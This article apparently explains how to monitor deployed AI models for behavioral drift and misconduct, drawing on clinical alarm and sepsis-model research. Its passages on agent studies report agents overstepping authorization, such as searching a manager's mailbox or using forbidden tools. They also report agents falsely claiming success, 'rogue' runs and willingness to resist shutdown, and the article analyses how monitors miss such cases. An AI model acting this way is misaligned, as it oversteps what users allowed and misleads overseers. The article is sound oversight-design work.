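| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With daily readings, the CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 days, compared with 44 for the simpler chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The simpler chart detects very large shifts faster, so engineers often run both.

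The figure of 465 applies to a team that keeps two totals, one for each direction of change. A single total, as in the formula above, gives a false alarm about every 931 readings. SAS's *CUSUMARL Function* explains that the false-alarm rates of the two totals add, so $1/931 + 1/931 \approx 1/465$. Both figures are averages, and with two totals the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 days is still roughly one in five.

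The run lengths apply when the average jumps to a new level and stays there. If the average instead rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, then without noise the CUSUM total stays at zero for the first ten days and passes the alarm threshold of 5 on day 24, when the drift has reached 1.2 standard deviations. Noise usually makes the alarm come somewhat earlier, but a CUSUM still cannot catch slow drift at its start.

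After an alarm, a team can use the last day the total was zero as a rough starting date for the change and check it against the release log. This estimate can be quite wrong. In the textbook's example, the total was last zero on the first reading, which would date the change six readings too early. After making a fix, the team can restart the total at 2.5 instead of zero. If a shift of one standard deviation remains, the chart then detects it in only 6.4 readings on average, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

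### How many answers each reading needs

Misbehavior is usually rare, so measuring its rate takes many answers. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are bad and a team wants to notice a rise to 3%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent answers needed at each time point is about

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

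The multiplier of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection at 80%. Kaplan uses the same multiplier, defining the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors.

| Bad answers rise from 2% to | Independent answers at each time point |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 3% | 3,800 |
| 4% | 1,100 |
| 6% | 370 |

A CUSUM can spread this work over time. With about 200 answers a day, the daily rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a rise from 2% to 3% is a shift of one standard deviation. The chart would detect it after an average of ten days, or 2,000 answers. This saves less work than it seems to, because the team must already have an accurate baseline. There would also be only about four bad answers on a normal day. Counts that small are skewed towards high values, so false alarms would probably be more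 frequent than the published run lengths suggest.

All these figures assume that the answers are independent, and answers to paraphrases of one question are not. If a model is willing to resist being shut down when someone asks in one way, it will probably give a similar answer to the other wordings. Kaplan's self-interest set has 30 questions in six wordings each, which makes 180 answers but only 30 independent questions. For $m$ wordings whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent answers is

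$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If answers to different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 answers give about as much information as 51 independent ones. A team that needed the equivalent of 3,800 independent answers would have to write about 2,200 different questions, each in six wordings. Asking one question many times also produces correlated answers, so each repeat adds less information than a new question would.

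Kaplan allows for this by resampling whole questions when calculating uncertainty, and cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a test meant to have a false-alarm rate of 5% has a rate of about 33%.

Asking both versions of a model the same questions makes the comparison more precise without requiring thousands of questions, because it removes differences in difficulty. Kaplan did this, which helps explain how only 30 questions could reveal a drift of a few points. A better judge would have helped much less, since the judge that labeled the answers accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

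### Choosing the baseline

A team also has to estimate the baseline, and an error in that estimate affects how it interprets every later reading. The average of sixteen daily readings has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too favorable by that amount, normal conduct looks slightly worse than the baseline, and SAS's table for a single total implies a false alarm every 142 days instead of every 931. If the estimate is too unfavorable by the same amount, a real shift of one standard deviation looks like a shift of 0.75 and takes 17 days to detect instead of 10.

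Updating the baseline too often is a more serious mistake, like a nurse comparing a fast breathing rate only with yesterday's equally fast one. Suppose a developer releases monthly updates that each lower the share of aligned answers by one percentage point, and the team's test has an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change. If the team compares each version only with the previous one, each comparison has about a 15% chance of flagging the change. After a year the model is 12 points worse, but every monthly report may have looked fine. If the team compares each version with the original release, it has an 80% chance of noticing the decline after three updates and is almost certain to notice it after six.

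Sometimes a team should reset the baseline, for example after deliberately making a model refuse more requests. This is safe if someone first examines and accepts the change, and if the team keeps the original release as a second comparison. Comparing with the previous version is still useful because it helps identify which update caused a problem.

Ideally, the team reruns the old version alongside the new one under the same conditions. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the team can rescore its stored answers with the current judge. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel out only if they are the same before and after the change. If the judge is a commercial model, an unannounced update to it could create apparent drift in a model that has not changed.

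### Changes behind an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison of versions, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's accuracy at counting "happy numbers", which involves repeated simple arithmetic, also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%.

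Between March and June, GPT-4 changed more in how it responded to an instruction than in its mathematical ability. The prompt asked it to reason step by step. In March it did, using 638 characters on average, but in June it mostly answered with a single word. When Chen and colleagues removed this request, the gap in accuracy was much smaller, with 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Half of the numbers in the first test were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, which gives an accuracy of about 50%. If the test had contained only composite numbers, the June version would have looked nearly perfect.

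The changes were far larger than ordinary variation. On the happy-number questions, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. Kaplan notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated tests on the same version, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

OpenAI offered those versions as separate dated snapshots, so a careful user could know which one was running. By contrast, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, a name that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior under that name reversed between August and October 2025. The comparison covered 14 opening prompts, each starting a 20-turn conversation in which another AI model played the user.

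Two tests two months apart cannot show when the change happened, or whether it came in one step or several. Daily probes could have narrowed down the date. The reversal was so large that even a simple limit on single readings would probably have been enough to detect it.

The same study gives a reason to take the baseline from the product people use. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for negative behavior per turn through the programming interface but 7.4 in the chat app, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. ChatGPT-5's scores were close, at about 2.0 and 2.3. A team that took its baseline through one route and later measured through the other could mistake a gap like GPT-4o's for drift.

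### Methods from clinical AI

Hospitals that use prediction software also have to monitor it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts for this, including CUSUM charts. They distinguish common-cause variation, which is predictable and unavoidable, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change and calls for an investigation. Where ordinary variation follows a known pattern, such as the seasons, they suggest modeling the pattern and charting only what remains. An AI company could do the same for differences between weekday and weekend use.

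They also separate a change in the patients from a change in how patients' measurements relate to their outcomes. Similarly, a chatbot's rate of flagged answers may rise because its users changed or because the model did. A team that also runs fixed probes, which use the same questions each time, can begin to tell which.

A successful warning makes the monitoring harder, because it changes the outcome. If software predicts that a patient will become ill and doctors prevent the illness, the prediction looks wrong. Looking only at untreated patients is not a simple solution, because they are mostly the ones the software rated as low-risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a version of CUSUM for this situation:

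1. From an initial period, estimate how often untreated patients with a given predicted risk have the bad outcome.
2. For each new untreated patient, calculate the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and the expected risk, using only earlier data to set the expectation.
3. Add up the gaps from every possible starting date, and keep the largest total in either direction.
4. Compare that total with a limit that the method recalculates over time, so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole monitoring period stays below a chosen level.

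This is the simplest form of the calculation. It suits AI monitoring because it allows for an uncertain baseline and limits the total risk of a false alarm. An ordinary CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm. The method works only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded risk are otherwise comparable, or if the difference between them stays constant over time.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on software that predicts nausea after surgery. When they left the software unchanged, an alarm sounded during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they kept retraining it, its predictions stayed accurate. This retraining differs from repeatedly resetting a baseline because they checked the retrained software against patients' actual outcomes, which do not drift along with the model.

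The same difficulty arises when a monitor blocks an agent's risky actions. Nobody learns what the blocked actions would have done, and the actions it allows are mostly safe. If the operator makes the monitor stricter, recorded harm can fall even while the agent's behavior gets worse. Counting all attempted actions, including the blocked ones, avoids part of this problem.

### How often to measure

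Hospitals have not settled how often to take observations. Difonzo found too little evidence to recommend routine continuous monitoring on general wards. *Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration* gives the usual interval as 6 to 12 hours and reports that an older early warning score is already raised, and still rising, a day before a transfer to intensive care. But *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* reports that most protocols call for one set of observations every eight hours and generally give only last-moment warnings, even when staff follow them fully. Both could be right, because a score can be above normal for a day before it reaches its trigger, and a trend chart would be most useful during that time.

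The gaps between observations can be longer than the schedule suggests. *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* found that nurses took observations in rounds, which were unevenly spaced on some wards. It suggests that wards with sicker patients hold four rounds a day instead of three, and notes that many observations interrupt patients' sleep.

It is hard to learn from hospital records how often patients should be checked. In *Frequency of Vital Signs Monitoring and its Association with Mortality*, a study of patients with severe sepsis in Uganda, each additional daily blood pressure reading was associated with 2.5 times the odds of death, even after adjustment for severity. The extra readings almost certainly did not cause the deaths. Staff probably checked the patients who worried them most more often, and the adjustment did not capture everything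 staff noticed. An AI company that tests a model more often after complaints will produce similarly misleading records.

For AI models, the number of answers in each reading matters as well as the time between readings. A team that spreads 200 daily answers over 24 hourly readings has about eight answers per reading and nearly five times as much noise in each. It might catch a large, sudden change sooner, but it won't detect slow drift much sooner. If it keeps the same CUSUM limit, it will also get a false alarm about every 19 days instead of every 465.

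How often to probe a model depends on how quickly its behavior can change. Daily probes suit unannounced updates and drift over weeks, and a developer should also test every change it makes itself. Neither is fast enough to catch an agent that exceeds its authority in the middle of a task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 648 simulated tasks. Each task could be completed within the rules but also offered an unauthorized shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details.

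Cao and colleagues tested 13 models over 25,207 runs, and the most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The tasks were designed to be tempting, so these figures don't estimate how often models overstep in ordinary use. In 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, which suggests that overstepping was usually avoidable. However, a human check of 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70%.

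Different violations were most common at different stages of a run. Taking too much data was most common between 20% and 50% of the way through. Going beyond the requested job, or carrying on after it should have ended, peaked between 60% and 80%, and using forbidden tools peaked after 70%. A check at the end of the task would come too late to prevent any of these. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting data gathering early in the run and checking later whether the job is already complete.

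Cao and colleagues use "drift" for any run with at least one violation, so a single forbidden action counts even without a gradual change. But when they repeated the whole benchmark, each model's violation rate had a standard deviation below two percentage points. An operator could therefore run a fixed set of such tasks after each update and track the violation rate with a CUSUM, in addition to checking actions as they happen. The operator would also need to track task completion. When they ran one Qwen model in a framework that separates planning from execution, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of its violation-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

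## Thresholds, rare events and the number of alerts

A company that checks every session, rather than a daily sample, makes millions of judgments a week, so even a tiny error rate produces thousands of false alerts. The number depends on the alert threshold the company sets and on how rare the misbehavior is.

Two figures describe a monitor at a given trigger: its sensitivity (the share of bad cases it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless cases it correctly ignores). Tests of AI monitors often report the opposites. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, uses the miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and the false alarm rate (one minus specificity), which other researchers call the false positive rate. A reviewer with an alert on the screen needs a different number, the chance that this alert is real. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it also depends on the base rate,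 the share of all cases that are bad:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives an example with 100 user requests, 8 of them malicious. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 7 of the malicious requests and 9 of the harmless ones, so its PPV is 44%. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector's PPV would be 0.9%. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because at that base rate a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

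Half of all alerts are real when $s/f$ equals the number of harmless cases for each bad one. *StepShield* (2026) compared monitors on agent runs of which 8.1% had gone rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs with a false positive rate of 5.6%, for a PPV of 60%. A monitor that matched fixed patterns caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so its PPV was 8.9%, barely better than picking runs at random. *StepShield* calls this base rate realistic, but serious misbehavior is probably much rarer. If it occurred in one run in 100,000, even the better monitor would raise about 5,900 false alerts for each real one.

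### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have already learned this with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into record software that many US hospitals use, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the best-known outside test, which Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published in 2021. Among 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the hospitalizations with an alert, less than double the 6.6% rate overall.

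The AUROC of Epic's sepsis model was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so its model could score well by flagging patients whom doctors had already recognized. An AI company that trains and tests a monitor only on incidents its staff have noticed could make the same mistake.

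A doctor who responded only to each patient's first alert would evaluate eight patients for every case of sepsis that developed later in the stay. Healthcare Innovation reports a figure of 109, which is also correct but counts only sepsis within the next four hours. A positive predictive value (PPV) means little without a time window and a statement of whether it counts patients or predictions.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it reduces false positives. That is true, but it could only have increased the number of missed cases.

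Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | Threshold score | Specificity | PPV | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
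|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the highest specificity but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Thresholds also differed widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer.

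Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. Other sepsis models also give mostly false alerts. *Transforming sepsis management* lists a PPV of about 27% for one in clinical use and 32% to 36% for a small pilot that added a language model.

### NEWS and transfers to intensive care

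NEWS also produces many alerts for each patient who needs intensive care. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a year of such transfers at a 200-bed Norwegian hospital. Of the 264 transfers, 62% came within 24 hours of a score of at least 5, and 46% within 24 hours of a score of at least 7. The patient had newly crossed the threshold of 5 in at most 31% of transfers. In the rest, the patient had either stayed below it or been above it for days, so staff probably learned little new from the score.

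Meanwhile, 18% of all ward admissions reached a score of 5 at some point. Over a year, staff recorded 12,212 such scores, or about 74 for each transfer that the score flagged. If each admission is counted only once, the ratio is about 13. Both ratios are rough because the transfers and the ward scores come from different years.

The score missed some conditions much more often than others. It flagged 64 of 75 transfers for respiratory failure but only 6 of 19 for internal bleeding, which fits the way the body keeps blood pressure up during bleeding. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these patients, but Torvik and colleagues report that those who scored below 5 had a median score of only 2 or 3, which is common on any ward.

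Some of the apparently false alerts were probably useful, because patients treated successfully on the ward after a high score needed no transfer. The study may therefore understate how often NEWS helps.

### Alarms in the first hour

Some alerts can be removed without any loss. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, where an AI model called BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Doctors complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The logs for 212 admissions confirmed this, with 16.5% of all alarms coming in the first hour.

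In the first hour after arrival, the alarm rate was 16.4% for patients who later developed organ failure and 17.4% for those who stayed stable. Because the rates were so similar, an alarm barely changed the odds of organ failure, and the hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors. This was fairly safe because doctors already pay close attention to new arrivals. An AI company could look for the same pattern by comparing how often each type of alert occurs in confirmed incidents and in harmless sessions.

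The logs also showed a fault that changing the alert threshold cannot fix. BEACON's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when a patient's last blood test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who are doing well.

### Ten million sessions a week

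Suppose an AI company handles 10 million sessions a week, and 100 of them contain serious misbehavior. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, far lower than that of any sepsis model above. It flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 0.9% of its roughly 10,090 alerts are real.

Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take 1,682 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 42 people. Each reviewer would read 240 alerts a week and find about two real cases, so it would be hard to stay attentive.

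The company also needs a large test to confirm that the rate is 0.1%. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless sessions, its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false alerts a week.

A second automated check on the flagged sessions can greatly reduce the review work. If it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it passes on 81 real alerts and 100 false ones, which one person could review in about 30 hours. However, it also misses nine more cases, bringing the total missed to 19.

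This assumes that the two systems make independent errors, so that the second check is no more likely to flag the monitor's false alerts than other harmless sessions. That is doubtful, because many of the 10,000 false alerts will come from sessions that look suspicious for a reason, such as a security team testing its own network or a novelist writing a swindler's emails. The same features may also trigger the second check. The table shows what happens if the second check's false positive rate is higher among these sessions.

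| False positive rate among flagged sessions | False alerts left | Real alerts left | PPV | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 81 | 45% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 500 | 81 | 14% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 81 | 4% | 8.7 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 81 | 1.6% | 21 |

Errors are especially likely to coincide when both systems use similar models or read the same information. *PreAct-Bench* found that Qwen models overlooked agents preparing something unethical mostly because the models either treated official-looking procedures as trustworthy or judged each step in isolation. Two Qwen monitors would probably share both weaknesses. In Bern, a second model reading the same old blood test could have been just as falsely reassuring as BEACON.

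Similarities between the monitor and the second check do less harm to sensitivity in this arrangement. If both recognize the same kinds of misbehavior, the second check will confirm more than 81 of the 90 real cases the monitor flagged, but it cannot recover the ten the monitor missed. Running both on every session and reviewing anything that either flags would miss only one case in 100 if their errors were independent, but it would produce about 110,000 false alerts.

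The company can measure the overlap by running the second check on several hundred alerts that reviewers have dismissed. The share that the check flags is the rate to look up in the table.

### OpenAI's published figures

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a language model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to people. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work). It raised no alerts at the highest severity in real conversations and about 1,000 at moderate severity, many of them from staff trying to provoke misbehavior.

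That is about 46 moderate alerts a week, which a small team could read. Even if all of them were false, the false positive rate for moderate alerts would be about 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example above. Tarre does not report how many alerts were real, or how many there were at lower severities.

Few alerts may also mean that the monitor misses a lot, and OpenAI says it cannot yet measure the miss rate confidently in real use. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring, but like Epic's early results this covers only problems that people noticed. The unknown miss rate also makes the absence of top-severity alerts hard to interpret. None in ten million suggests a true rate below about one in three million if the monitor catches every such case, but the true rate could be ten times higher if it catches only one in ten.

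eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI has since begun halting a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company with that deadline needs enough reviewers for its busiest hour. The 10,090 alerts in the example arrive at an average of 60 an hour, which would keep ten people occupied day and night. During a burst of alerts, they could not clear every false one in time, and harmless work would stop.

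### Choosing a trigger

The right trigger depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. Medical researchers express this as a threshold probability. *Predicting Prolonged Apnea During Nurse-Administered Procedural Sedation*, which concerns alarms for patients who stop breathing, explains that a threshold of 0.5 treats avoiding a false alarm as equally important as catching a real event. A lower threshold gives more weight to catching the event. If catching one case is worth reading $R$ false alerts, the net benefit of a trigger, measured in caught cases, is

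$$\text{net benefit} = \text{real alerts} - \frac{\text{false alerts}}{R}$$

The table applies this to the same 10 million sessions. The middle row is the monitor described above, and the other two are invented to show what a stricter or looser trigger might do.

| Trigger | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Reviewers | Net benefit, $R$ = 1,000 | Net benefit, $R$ = 200 |
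|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 1,000 | 4 | 59 | 55 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 42 | 80 | 40 |
| Loose | 97% | 1% | 97 | 100,000 | 417 | −3 | −403 |

A PPV of 0.9% is therefore acceptable if a miss is bad enough. With $R$ at 1,000, the middle trigger is the best of the three. The loose trigger catches seven more cases, but each additional case takes about 12,900 more reviews, roughly a year of one person's work. A team should judge a looser trigger by the alerts it adds, because its average PPV overstates how often those alerts are correct.

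The number of reviewers may force a team to use a stricter trigger. Ten people can read 2,400 alerts a week. If they use the middle trigger and read alerts in random order, they get through about a quarter and find 21 real cases. With the strict trigger, they read every alert and find 60. They could find at least as many with the middle trigger by reading the highest-scoring alerts first until they run out of time. Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate net benefit when staff can act on only some alerts in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*.

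Some hospital teams already choose triggers this way. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes showing clinicians a table of the number of alerts, PPV and sensitivity at several thresholds, then letting them pick a threshold whose alerts they can manage. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI agents that falsely report success. When a simple text classifier flagged the top 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were correct. The strongest language-model judge caught only 13% at the same flag rate.

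Ranking by risk alone may waste some of the reviewers' time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking AI answers by

$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk} \times \text{ease of correction} \times \text{impact}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

A test of the idea used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But ranking by review value caught about 102 errors that reviewers could correct from the available evidence, compared with 43 for ranking by risk alone.

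The method would need changes before anyone used it for misbehavior. Park and colleagues built the errors themselves and assigned each type an ease of correction. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unread, because they were harder to correct. For a deployed model, it would make more sense to first review sessions in which someone can still prevent the harm, so reviewers would check an agent that is still working before one that has finished.

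### Why trends need a different trigger

A company applies its session trigger millions of times a week but may check the overall trend only once. Suppose it sets both triggers at three standard deviations in the worse direction. If the readings follow a normal distribution, chance alone will push them past that threshold 0.135% of the time. The weekly check would then raise a false alarm about once every 14 years, while the session trigger would raise 13,500 a week across 10 million sessions.

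Signals too weak to justify reviewing individual sessions can still reveal a trend. Suppose the share of sycophantic sessions rises from 2% to 3%, and a classifier catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Before the rise, only one flagged session in eight is sycophantic, so reading every flagged session would be a poor use of time. But the share of flagged sessions rises from 11.2% to 11.8%. In a sample of 100,000 sessions, that increase is about six times the variation expected from chance.

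When misbehavior is rare, the number of raw alerts is a poor guide to the trend. If serious cases in the earlier example doubled from 100 to 200 a week, the monitor's alerts would rise from 10,090 to 10,180. The weekly total varies by about 100 through chance alone, so the rise would not stand out. After the second check, if its errors were independent of the monitor's, the total would rise from 181 to 262, with chance variation of only about 13.

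The false positive rate can also change, perhaps because a new group of customers does more security work. An increase from 0.1% to 0.101% would add 100 false alerts a week, slightly more than the doubling of real misbehavior adds. The company should therefore track the cases that reviewers confirm, and keep the session trigger and the share of alerts that reviewers read constant. If it loosens the trigger, confirmed cases may rise even though the model has not changed.

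With millions of sessions, almost any change in the flag rate is statistically significant. The limit for a trend should depend on the smallest change worth investigating and on how much the rate normally varies from week to week.

The Bern hospital used a separate limit of this kind to monitor BEACON itself. Noori and colleagues compared the model's AUROC for men and women over successive 18-day periods and tracked the gap with a CUSUM. For circulatory failure, the CUSUM reached 0.231, just above its warning limit of 0.225, and then fell back. Noori and colleagues think small patient groups in some periods probably caused the spike. Someone had to check the data after that alarm, but no doctor had to go to a patient's bedside.

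## How too many alerts weaken the response

False alerts take up reviewers' time and may also make people slower to respond to real ones. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a death that made the news in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. The US agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

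Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days to find out how many alarms staff face. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, set off 45% of these alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were too.

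### False alarms and unimportant ones

A false alarm signals an event that is not happening. A patient brushing their teeth, for example, can shake the electrodes enough to produce what looks like a deadly heart rhythm. Other alarms are true but require no action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the alarms (7%) were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

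An alarm is nonactionable if it is false, or if it is true but needs no action. The mix of the two varies from ward to ward. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) classified 2,445 alarms at a children's hospital. In intensive care, 24% were false, 63% were true but needed no action, and 13% were actionable. On a general ward, 61% were false, 38% were true but needed no action, and 1% were actionable.

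AI monitors have the same two problems. Some alerts are false, as when a classifier mistakes a novelist's draft for a real fraud. Others are correct but don't require anyone to step in, as when a classifier flags a security team's authorized attack on its own network. A more accurate classifier would reduce only the false alerts.

### Two video studies of nurses

For the 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues put cameras in the rooms of 40 children, half in intensive care and half on the ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

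| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response (minutes) | Intensive care: time to answer 75% of alarms | Ward: median response (minutes) | Ward: time to answer 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward it did not rise steadily, although the slowest responses became much slower.

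The 16-minute figure comes from only 27 alarms. The study was also too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. When a child's monitor sounds 80 times in two hours, the nurse may be busy, or may have just checked the child and know why the monitor keeps sounding.

A larger study that Bonafide's group published in 2017 did not confirm the link. The group filmed 551 hours of care given to 100 children by 38 nurses. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, but several other factors did.

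| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Alarm for any other condition | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm had needed it | 10.7 |
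| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift. But the average response time to actionable alarms was under one minute.

### Fatigue or good judgment

The 2017 results are evidence against the simplest form of the alarm fatigue hypothesis, that a burst of useless alarms slows the response to the next one. Alarm fatigue might still build up over a shift or a career. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* attributes slower responses late in a shift to "chronic alarm fatigue". But ordinary tiredness would have the same effect, and experienced nurses may respond more slowly because they better recognize which alarms can wait. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering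 framework* (2026), an interview study, even suggests that experience protects against alarm fatigue.

Bonafide and colleagues propose that nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening and hurry accordingly. Much of the table fits this explanation. An alarm for a lethal rhythm calls for a fast response, and a child who needed help earlier may need it again. A nurse has less reason to hurry when a parent is in the room, because the parent can call someone if the child looks worse.

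Nurses in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit also seemed to choose which alarms to answer. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten babies for about 2,400 hours. When the nurse was out of the room, someone came within 90 seconds for 26% of critical alarms. Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and more likely to come when the alarm was long or the baby was unstable. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, so there was often nothing left to treat by the time a nurse could arrive.

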